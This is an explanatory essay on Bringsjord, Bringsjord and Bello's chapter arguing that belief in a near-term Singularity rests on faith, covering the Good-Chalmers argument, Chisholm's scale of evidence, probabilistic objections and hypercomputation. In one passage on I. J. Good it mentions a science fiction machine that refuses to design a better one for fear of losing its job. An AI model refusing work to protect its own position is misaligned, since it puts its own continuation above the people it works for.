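# "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic": the argument of Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello that expecting an intelligence explosion is an act of faith

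## The chapter and the argument it attacks

In the philosophical essay "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that people who expect an intelligence explosion to make machines vastly more intelligent than humans within a century hold that belief on faith. In such an explosion, intelligent machines would design more intelligent machines, which would do the same in turn. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe certain things despite having little or no evidence for them.

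"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" appeared in 2012 as chapter 19 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited for Springer. The editors placed it in the part headed "Skepticism" and followed it with two short replies, by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", and the futurist Michael Anissimov. Selmer Bringsjord worked in computer science and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, Alexander Bringsjord at Motalen, a company also in Troy, and Bello at the US Office of Naval Research. All three have published other work on artificial intelligence. The publication list of Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, includes his joint work with Bello on how to build a moral machine and his 2017 essay with Alexander Bringsjord on the economics of a world full of AI.

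Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello conclude that believers in the Singularity rely on faith, but they write that this "in no way implies" that the belief is false. They compare the case to that of friends who hold religious doctrines without argument. One can recognize that such friends rely on faith and still not declare their doctrines false. The authors nevertheless doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering, whatever their standing in religion.

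In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord, writing without Bello, posted a harsher abstract under the same title on the volume's website. They concluded that belief in The Singularity should not be taken seriously, unless one wants to welcome it as a religious view "of the lowest order", beneath religious views that respect argument or observation. They described fideism as belief with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary, whereas the published chapter says "little or no evidence". They also held that plain facts, such as a toddler's superiority to any computer in conversation, count against The Singularity. The chapter uses the toddler only to show that nobody can simply see human-level AI coming, and it drops the phrase "of the lowest order". Their own estimate hardly softened, though, and the chapter still calls it "highly unlikely" that humans will produce human-level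 AI.

### Logicist AI and the demand for proof

The chapter asks believers for a deductive argument, which may seem an odd thing to want from a forecast. Selmer Bringsjord's other work makes the request easier to understand. He is a leading advocate of logicist AI, the approach that builds and explains intelligence through formal logic and explicit, checkable argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry he wrote with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, describes how such a system works. A designer gives the machine a starting stock of beliefs, written as formulas in some logical system. What the machine senses arrives as further formulas. From the two together it infers which action will serve its goals, acts, senses the result and revises its beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Bringsjord and Licato, in *New-Millennium Logic, Computing, & the Mind*, describe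 the classical aim of AI as a machine that can itself use logic at the human level. (The label does not tie these researchers to the older logicism of Frege and Russell, which was a programme for formalizing mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*.)

Bringsjord has long been committed to logic-based AI. He and Michael Zenzen published *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI* in 1991, and in *The logicist manifesto* (2008) he argued that logic-based AI should become a field of its own, entirely separate from connectionism, the approach that uses artificial neural networks. He also has doubts about where AI will end up, and was to write the "no" side of *Will AI Succeed?*, a planned debate book.

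His software for checking arguments comes closest to the chapter's method. *Slate* (Bringsjord, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) introduces the program, also called Slate, with a murder puzzle. Someone who lives in Dreadsbury Mansion has killed Aunt Agatha, and only Agatha, the butler and Charles live there. The other clues include "a killer always hates his victim, and is never richer than his victim". An imaginary user first tries the hypothesis that the butler did it, and Slate finds it inconsistent with the clues. The user then asks for a proof that Charles did it. Slate finds none and produces a countermodel, a possible situation in which every clue holds and Charles is innocent because Agatha killed herself. The countermodel shows only that suicide is consistent with the clues, so the user asks whether it follows from them. Slate finds a deductive proof that it does. The user can then write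 out the argument in as much detail as he likes, and the program certifies each inference.

Slate also handles uncertain premises. Users label them on a nine-point scale of strength, adapted from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, that runs from "certainly false" to "certain". The program carries the labels through the argument, so a weak premise is reflected in the conclusion's label. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello apply the same scale to The Singularity and mention Slate in a footnote. In effect, they follow a Slate user's steps by hand, laying out the argument, checking its form, grading the premises and looking for the weakest one.

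Logicism explains why believers must give an explicit argument, but not why that argument must be deductive. The encyclopedia entry stresses that logicist AI is not tied to any one mode of reasoning, and Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), including Bello, work on logics for inductive argument in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*. The restriction to deduction is an extra choice made for this chapter, and it reflects the authors' strict view that anyone who believes a claim of this kind ought to have an outright proof of it.

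### What S asserts

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello use "The Singularity" to mean the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than people. They write S for the proposition that this will happen in the near future, meaning within a century, so S is true only if the machines arrive before about 2112. They leave out other ideas associated with the term, such as human minds living on outside biological bodies.

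Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello regard a century as very generous, and they list earlier forecasts to show it: I. J. Good expected the event by 2000, Vinge between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky by 2021 and Ray Kurzweil by 2030. They add Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that machines would match people in the use of language by 2000, which "turned out to fall completely flat". The first four forecasts come from *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), in which the philosopher David Chalmers set out the modern form of the argument. That paper gives Kurzweil's 2030 as a date for human-level AI and Vinge's range as one for intelligence above the human level, so neither is a forecast of vastly superior machines. The list still shows that most enthusiasts expected the event in less than a century. Chalmers is an exception. He argues for "within centuries", which Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello note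 but set aside as too long a range to count as the foreseeable future.

### Good's reasoning

The argument under attack goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

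Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. The chapter's quotation stops just before this condition, as Chalmers's does. The omission doesn't matter here, because the condition concerns whether the explosion would go well for people, and S is only about whether the machines arrive.

Good's "unquestionably" covers only what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. He was more careful about getting that far, calling it "fairly probable" that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, then one could have ultraintelligence at double the cost. He called the whole work speculative and said that this early stage of research needed speculation most. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine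 could still improve itself bit by bit. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, the approach that Bringsjord wanted to separate from his own field.

### Two versions of one argument

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into premises and a conclusion, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later named the result the Good-Chalmers argument. The argument uses three grades of machine. For Chalmers, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The chapter keeps these labels but not the comparison with a mouse, and adds HI for human intelligence.

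| | Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | There will be AI (created by HI). | There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). |
| P2 | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (created by AI). | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
| P3 | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (created by AI+). | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
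| Conclusion | There will be AI++ (= S will occur). | There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters). |

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello read Good's paragraph as support for P2, but it fits P3 better. Good starts from a machine that already surpasses every human and argues that it would lead to even more intelligent machines. Chalmers uses Good's argument for that step, from AI+ to AI++.

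More importantly, the chapter omits the phrase "absent defeaters" from Chalmers's version of P1. For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research could be one. Without the phrase, P1 is a bolder claim than the one Chalmers made, and so harder to defend. If the world's governments permanently banned AI research next year, the chapter's P1 would probably turn out false, but the ban would not count against Chalmers's P1.

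Dropping the time frames, by contrast, makes P1 easier to accept. Chalmers reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, but the chapter's P1 has no date, so it is true even if human-level AI arrives in the year 5000. This breaks the link between the premises and S, the conclusion the authors want. They call the argument formally valid, but it is valid only for the conclusion that there will be AI++, and the equals sign in the chapter's last line wrongly treats that conclusion as the same as S. Suppose AI arrives in 2150, AI+ in 2170 and AI++ in 2190. Then all three premises are true, in both the chapter's wording and Chalmers's, but S is false because its century ran out around 2112.

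Adding dates to the premises would repair the argument but make each premise harder to defend. Someone who starts from Chalmers's version must also add the premise that no defeater will intervene. So anyone who believes S because of this argument alone believes more than it supports. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello could have said so in a paragraph, without appealing to the theory of computation. But this criticism does not apply to Chalmers, who never claimed S. He put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. S requires two further steps after human-level AI, so those figures leave open whether he expects S at all. The encyclopedia entry also gives the three premises without dates or defeaters, but this matters less there because its definition of The Singularity does not require it to happen within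 a century.

Chalmers also said in 2010 that he would not try to give knockdown arguments. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to a journal symposium on the paper, he explains that the premises were there to make sceptics say which one they reject. He supported P1 by the prospect of emulating a human brain on a computer and by the fact that evolution has already produced intelligence once, P2 by the way technologies can usually be extended, and P3 by a thesis about how gains in intelligence feed into gains in the ability to design. The chapter reproduces the premises without these supports. By Chalmers's count, Bringsjord was one of about seven wholehearted sceptics among 26 contributions, and one of only three who engaged with the arguments in detail. Chalmers was judging "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", a 2012 companion paper that Bringsjord wrote alone.

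In their overview of the volume, Eden and colleagues say that advocates also make an inductive "Argument from Acceleration", which extends past trends in computing and economic growth into the coming decades. Bringsjord's encyclopedia entry lists two main arguments for The Singularity, Good's and one from the growth of computer hardware. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello treat Good's as the main serious one. They dismiss faster hardware in passing, and Chalmers agrees with them that speed alone is not enough.

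### From the argument to faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello argue by elimination. They count S among beliefs about events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed (abbreviated "wutr"), like the Christian belief in the Resurrection. Such a belief, they say, can rest on reason, perception or faith.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello hold that belief in S rests on reason only if a valid deductive argument with at least probable premises supports it, and they take the Good-Chalmers argument as the candidate. They deny that P1 is certain, or even beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can match. They also deny that it is probable, because after a long history of research the machines of 2012 still could not write simple programs from a mathematical description. They concede that this last point "isn't much of an argument",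 but add that believers cannot say what the difference in intelligence between a human and an AI+ would consist in. Perception does not support the belief either, since nobody has observed a machine of the required kind and they see nothing in existing machines that points to one. They conclude that belief in S rests on faith.

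## When is a belief held on faith?

### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello apply their test only to beliefs about wutr events, and explain the three properties mainly by example. An event is temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and immediate future. Their examples include the Resurrection of Jesus, the American Revolutionary War, the death of Adolf Hitler, an earthquake that drops much of California into the Pacific, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians.

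An event is weighty if rational people would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it had happened or was coming. The Resurrection is weighty in this sense, but a tiny violation of the laws of physics in some lifeless corner of the universe is not, and hardly anyone would call it a miracle. An event is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet seen, but the authors apply this condition loosely. They count the Resurrection as unseen because later generations could not witness it, even though the New Testament reports that people at the time met the risen Jesus.

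S has all three properties. Vastly more intelligent machines do not exist yet, and people who expect them already think about how to prepare. The authors claim only that belief in The Singularity has the same structure as belief in a miracle, and they stress that they are not calling The Singularity itself supernatural.

Belief in many ordinary events has that structure too. The American Revolutionary War was weighty and nobody alive today saw it, so belief in it is a wutr belief, like belief in the Resurrection. A good test for faith should therefore not classify ordinary historical knowledge as faith.

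### Chisholm's scale and the three grounds

To grade how well supported a proposition is, the authors use Chisholm's nine levels. These are the upper five, with examples based on theirs:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" |
| Evident | "There is a coffee cup in front of me", for a healthy and sober person looking at one |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The guilt of a defendant whom a US jury may properly convict of murder |
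| Probable | The guilt of a defendant against whom the evidence leans, but not strongly enough to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A proposition on which a perfectly rational person is agnostic and would not bet either way |

Four more levels run down from there to "certainly false".

Chisholm defined his levels by comparing how reasonable it is, given the evidence, to believe a proposition, deny it or withhold judgement, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*. If you see a small furry animal with a tail in the distance, believing that it is a dog is more reasonable than denying it, but withholding judgement is more reasonable than either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, turn these comparisons into a formal logic. A proposition is beyond reasonable doubt if believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement. It has "some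 presumption in favor" if believing it is merely more reasonable than believing its denial. The chapter's "probable" is roughly at this lower level, so withholding judgement on a probable proposition may still be the most reasonable attitude.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello then define three views about what a wutr belief needs. *Rationalism* requires a valid deductive argument. Its premises must be certain under strong rationalism, evident under moderate rationalism, and only probable under weak rationalism. *Empiricism* requires the believer to perceive the being or event directly, with normally working senses, though valid deduction may extend what the believer perceives. *Fideism* endorses belief on little or no evidence, meaning that every argument for the proposition has at least one premise at or below counterbalanced.

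Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello are strong rationalists, which is a very demanding position. Their example of what a strong rationalist may believe is "1 = 1 or Q", where Q can be any proposition. That statement is certain, but it doesn't show whether Q is true. Logic and a person's knowledge of their own mind cannot establish that a war took place or that an earthquake is coming, so a strong rationalist would have to give up most of history and every forecast. Chisholm was more lenient and allowed people to believe a proposition unless they had evidence against it.

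The charge of fideism against believers in S does not depend on strong rationalism, because the authors accept weak rationalism as enough to avoid it. Nobody can perceive an event that has not happened yet, so no forecast can meet the definition of empiricism. A believer in S must therefore be a weak rationalist or a fideist, however strong the evidence is.

### Other comparisons with religion

Some critics compare The Singularity with religion because of what its advocates promise. *Software Immortals*, the preceding chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, examines the prediction that people will live on as software. Its author, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, calls this outlook "techno-supernaturalism" and finds close parallels in older doctrines. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, identifies the "spiritual body" that St Paul promised with a simulated body. The philosopher Nick Bostrom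 describes a future bliss that present-day humans cannot imagine, and the medieval rabbi Maimonides said the same of the world to come.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize a similar thesis from Robert Geraci's earlier work. Geraci holds that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings. In both the predictions and the writings, people feel alienated in their weak and mortal bodies, and a glorious new world is coming that they will enter in a transformed state.

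Beliefs with similar content can differ in how good their evidence is. A warning of nuclear war is apocalyptic, but it may rest on excellent intelligence reports. The similarity also has little to do with S, which does not include life as software.

Proudfoot also accuses techno-supernaturalists of relying on faith. Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could preserve. He concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, even if he were then destroyed, yet he keeps the theory as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot describes this as belief despite perceived falsehood. Her evidence is better than that of Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, because she relies on what Kurzweil himself admits, whereas they infer faith from the failure of an argument that its defenders consider sound.

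In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the quality of the evidence and does not mention faith. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad replies that fast growth often slows. A well-known model from 1960 implied an infinite world population by 2026, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research also tends to become harder as people make the easy discoveries. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis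 is implausible at the outset and deserves low credence without very strong evidence.

Thorstad's objection is a matter of degree, and evidence of any kind could in principle answer it. The fideism charge is about whether the believer has an argument of the right form. The two charges also target different claims, since Thorstad doubts explosive growth, and S could come true without it through eighty years of steady progress.

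Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, study how both sides of the debate argue. They call people who expect human-level AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science cannot settle by proof:

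- whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognize it
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant

They conclude that the transformationalist case, at least in its strongest form, relies on "a sort of faith in technology". They also find unproved assumptions among the skeptics. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, and in the United States it has since reached about 92%. If every unproved belief about the future of AI were an act of faith, confident predictions that progress will stall would be too. The charge of faith fits people who call an intelligence explosion inevitable much better than people who call it likely.

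### Are there only three grounds?

The authors' argument by elimination is sound only if their list of grounds is complete, but the list seems to omit three common kinds of evidence.

A belief can rest on induction rather than perception or deduction. Suppose geologists dig trenches across a Californian fault and find that it has ruptured about every 150 years for the past 1,500 years, most recently 140 years ago. They forecast a large earthquake within a century. They have not perceived the coming earthquake, and their forecast does not follow deductively from the record, because the fault could stop rupturing. But it would be absurd to say they believe in the earthquake on faith.

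A belief can also rest on inference to the best explanation. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012. Before then, many of them expected to find it because the theory that included it explained so much else. They had not observed the particle, and a theory's success does not logically guarantee that everything in it exists.

The third is testimony, such as the letters, records and work of historians through which people today know about the American Revolutionary War. The definition of empiricism requires direct perception, so it excludes such knowledge. In practice the authors apply it less strictly. They describe one argument for the Resurrection and another for the Incarnation as empiricist, although the modern writers who made those arguments witnessed neither event. Religious faith can also draw on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's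 *Faith* distinguishes faith that is sensitive to evidence from faith that is not, and counts the testimony of other believers as evidence for the first kind.

Testimony is also relevant to S, because Bostrom based his expectations about human-level AI partly on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited responded to the more recent survey, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. These are good reasons to give the surveys less weight, but they are still some evidence.

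The best repair is to put such evidence into the premises. The geologists can add the premise "If a fault has ruptured this regularly for 1,500 years, it will rupture again within the next century". Their argument is then deductively valid, and the trench record makes the new premise probable. The physicists and historians can do the same, which makes all three groups weak rationalists. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello seem to allow this. They count the philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose case for God is cumulative and inductive, as a weak rationalist because he argues only that God's existence is more probable than not.

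With this repair the list is complete enough for the authors' purpose, but the requirement of deductive form no longer excludes much. If the evidence made S itself probable, a believer could use S as the only premise and validly conclude S, which would persuade nobody but would satisfy the definition. Whether belief in S is fideistic therefore depends on whether the premises are probable. To show that believers in S are fideists, the authors must show that at least one premise of the Good-Chalmers argument is no better than counterbalanced once all the inductive evidence, explanation and testimony are considered. By their own definition, they must then do the same for every other argument for S.

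### Bad arguments and fideism

Even if Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello showed that every argument for S is weak, it would not follow that believers in S are fideists in the usual philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's definition of a fideist as someone who "urges reliance on faith rather than reason" in philosophical and religious matters. Fideism is a doctrine about how people ought to form certain beliefs, not another name for religious belief.

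The chapter's definition of fideism also describes a doctrine, since it begins with "the view that one ought to believe". But the authors apply the word to anyone whose arguments fall short. Someone who offers a bad argument for S has not thereby adopted the rule that people should believe without evidence. If anything, offering an argument suggests that they think reasons are needed.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello also use "fideism" unusually when they name Pascal among the believers who regard it as wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the four philosophers most commonly associated with fideism. According to the encyclopedia, the word is now mainly a term of abuse, and few people apply it to themselves. A more accurate way to state the chapter's conclusion, without the word, is that believers in S are more confident than their evidence allows. This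 is a serious criticism, but it is much closer to Thorstad's than the chapter's title suggests.

### The weakest link

The test also gives odd results when the premises have probabilities. Suppose AI++ can arrive only after AI and then AI+, and Ann and Ben both believe it will arrive. Ann gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.6, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Ben is almost sure of the first two steps but has no idea about the last.

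| | AI | AI+, given AI | AI++, given AI+ | Probability of AI++ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | Weak rationalist |
| Ben | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | Fideist |

Ann passes the test because each of her premises is more likely than not, while Ben fails it because one of his premises is counterbalanced. Yet by their own figures, Ben's conclusion is more than twice as likely to be true as Ann's.

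Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello base their verdicts on what they call the "weakest-link principle", that an argument is only as strong as its weakest part. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formal version, a conclusion gets the strength of its weakest premise, provided that the premises are close in strength (within two levels of each other, by default). This rule suits a scale like Chisholm's, whose levels are ordered but have no numerical values to multiply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want a system that lay people can use, and they note that many people struggle with raw probabilities.

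The rule correctly sets an upper limit, since a chain of steps cannot be more probable than its least probable step. But the chain can be far less probable than that, because the uncertainty accumulates. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket will very probably lose. Together, these thousand claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss this lottery paradox and answer that a person can believe a proposition and its denial with different strengths. But their rule still gives "no ticket will win" as much strength as the claim that one particular ticket will lose.

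A better test would require the conclusion itself to be probable. Ann and Ben would then both fail, because neither has grounds for thinking that AI++ is more likely than not. If the three premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of almost 0.8 to make the conclusion more likely than not. This test is harder for believers in S to pass than the paper's own, but failing it gives less reason to speak of faith. Ann's mistake is failing to notice how much three moderate doubts together lower the probability of the conclusion.

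### Planning for S without believing it

In his reply to the chapter, Vinge rejects the demand for deductive argument. He writes that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics", and that scientists do best when they combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. Such experiments are rarely feasible for future technology, so he recommends that planners consider a range of scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming about. He accepts that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic". Without such entrepreneurs, he says, there would be fewer failures, but society would lose or delay many wonderful innovations.

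Vinge's first point does not count against weak rationalism, which already allows for uncertain premises. His point about scenarios is more useful, because planning for an event does not require believing that it will happen. A city can store emergency supplies without believing that an earthquake will strike this decade. The charge of fideism applies only to people who believe S, not to planners who treat S as one scenario among several. It may well apply to Vinge's entrepreneurs, but he sees their faith as useful.

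Chalmers made a similar point in reply to critics who thought other topics more important. He wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Someone who gives S a probability of 1% does not believe S, but still has a good reason to study it.

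The reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, which the authors mention in a note and set aside. Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that believers would gain an infinite reward if he does, so betting on God is worthwhile however small the chance. The authors observe that someone who accepts this may decide to believe even when the evidence is counterbalanced. This reason for believing is practical and does not make the belief more likely to be true.

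Chalmers's argument differs from Pascal's Wager in two ways. Chalmers recommends study, which people can choose to do and which may change their minds, whereas Pascal has to explain how people could make themselves believe. Chalmers also does not assume an infinite reward, so his conclusion depends on how probable the singularity is. His case for a hundred researchers would be much harder to make if the odds were one in a billion, but odds that low would not affect Pascal's argument.

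## Could human minds exceed any computer?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello doubt P1, the premise that people will create human-level AI, partly because human minds might be more powerful, in the exact sense used in the theory of computation, than any ordinary computer.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described the standard mathematical model of a computer in 1936. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Hypercomputation*, a Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. An instruction for a given state and symbol specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine halts when no instruction applies. For example, a machine can check whether a row of 1s has an even length by switching between an "even so far" state and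 an "odd so far" state at each 1.

A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and tape. A universal Turing machine can read the description of any other Turing machine and imitate it, much as a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs.

Turing machines cannot compute everything. For example, none can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program may not settle the question. Suppose a program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. If it is still running after a thousand years, we still don't know whether it will ever stop.

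Turing proved that no Turing machine solves this problem in general. Suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore halt if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

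Hypercomputation is information processing that computes functions no Turing machine can compute. The mathematicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis specified one kind of hypercomputer, the infinite-time Turing machine, in 2000. It completes infinitely many steps and then carries on, with each square showing the value it settled on. (A further rule covers squares that never settle.) Such a machine can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. It writes 0 in a spare square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program halts. After infinitely many steps it reads the square:

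| Program | Square after 1,000 steps | After 1 million steps | After infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts at step 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 1,000 steps the two programs look the same, because a 0 means only that the program has not halted yet. A 0 shows that a program never halts only if it is read after infinitely many steps. An ordinary Turing machine can do everything in this procedure except that final reading.

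Hypercomputers have limits too. *Hypercomputation* (2012), a later survey with the same main title as Ord's, points out that Turing's proof works for whole classes of machines, so no hypercomputer can solve the halting problem for its own class. Nobody has built a hypercomputer, but Ord considers this poor evidence that nobody could, because the question depends on the laws of physics as well as mathematics.

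### Is premise 1 certain?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello use hypercomputation first to show that P1 is not certain. They ask the reader to suppose three things:

- people are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines, such as infinite-time Turing machines
- AI works at the level of Turing machines
- the process by which people create AI is itself one that a Turing machine could carry out

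They leave the rest of the proof to the reader, but it is short. If these suppositions hold, people can compute something that no AI can, such as the answer to the halting problem, so AI never reaches the human level. (This assumes that a human-level machine must be able to compute every function people can.) Since the suppositions are consistent, so is the denial of P1. Nobody can therefore derive P1 from the standard axioms of logic and set theory, and they conclude that P1 is not certain.

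That last step is a mistake, because a proposition can be certain without following from mathematics. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello themselves list "I exist" among the certainties on Chisholm's scale, and set theory does not imply that any particular person exists.

Their conclusion is still true, but it doesn't depend on the theory of computation, because P1 is a forecast and forecasts of this kind are never certain.

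### Is there a reasonable doubt?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello then go further and claim that it is not beyond reasonable doubt that believers in hypercomputing minds are wrong. From this they infer that none of the three premises is beyond reasonable doubt, an argument they call "water-tight".

A consistent story is not enough to create reasonable doubt. The claim that a murder defendant has an unknown identical twin who committed the crime is consistent with all of mathematics, but a jury may ignore it unless there is some reason to think the twin exists. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello likewise need some reason to think that minds hypercompute, but in the chapter they only refer readers to earlier publications for it.

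The argument also fails against P2 and P3, even if minds do hypercompute. P2 is the premise that if there is AI, there will be AI+. Logicians ordinarily count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and the Good-Chalmers argument is valid without any stronger reading. If AI never arrives because minds hypercompute, P1 is false, but so is the first part of P2, which makes P2 true. There will be no AI+ either, so P3 is true for the same reason.

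Greater doubt about P1 can even make P2 more probable. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives, and a 90% chance that AI+ follows if AI arrives. Her probability for P2 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%. If she reads about hypercomputation and raises her estimate of the chance that AI never arrives to 40%, her probability for P2 rises to 94%.

P2 could instead mean that any human-level AI would be able to create something better. The possibility that no such AI will exist is no reason to doubt this either. To dispute it, Bringsjord would need a separate argument about what machines can create, which he offers in his companion paper.

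Doubt about P1 alone would keep the whole argument from being beyond reasonable doubt. But that doubt would make believers in S fideists only if hypercomputing minds were likely enough to make P1 counterbalanced at best.

### Bringsjord's case for hypercomputing minds

Bringsjord has argued for many years that minds hypercompute, most fully in *Superminds* (2003), written with Zenzen. They hold that people compute as Turing machines do, also hypercompute, and have further properties that no machine of any kind could have.

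Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004), in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, try to infer what is actual from what is possible. A reviewer reduced their argument to three steps. First, no Turing machine can possibly solve the halting problem. Second, it is logically possible for a person to solve it, because we can imagine someone carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time, for example by taking half a minute over the first step, a quarter over the next and so on. Third, people's computational ability therefore exceeds that of Turing machines. The reviewer remarked that a person might find this "less than convincing".

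The argument rests on a respectable principle, that if a person were a Turing machine, whatever is possible for the person would be possible for the machine. But the comparison is unfair, because we can just as easily imagine a laptop that doubles its speed at every step. Ord's survey includes "accelerated Turing machines" that work this way. If the imaginary person were proof that people hypercompute, this laptop would be proof that laptops do too. And a power that someone could have in some logically possible world, such as jumping over the moon, may be one that nobody has in this one.

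*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues, 2006) starts from a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel that the human mind has a power "converging to infinity". It connects this remark with the busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in the early 1960s. The function's value for n is the largest number of 1s that any Turing machine with n states leaves on its tape, counting only machines that use just the symbols 0 and 1, start on a blank tape and eventually halt. The values for one to four states are 1, 4, 6 and 13, and after that they soon become enormous. No Turing machine can compute the function for every n, because finding the largest number requires knowing which machines will never halt.

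Mathematicians found these values one at a time, and a mind whose power converged to infinity could keep finding them forever. But the values found so far are no evidence of hypercomputation, because an ordinary program can store any finite list of numbers and print the right one on request. Everything else people have computed is also finite, so some Turing machine could reproduce all of it. Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues describe their argument as "formidable, not conclusive".

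Bringsjord (2009) adds two simpler pieces of evidence in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*. One is that Descartes's 1637 prediction, that no machine would ever match people in conversation or all-round competence, still held. This was a fair description of the machines of 2009, but such a gap can have many causes, such as poor programs, so it is weak evidence of what a Turing machine could do in principle.

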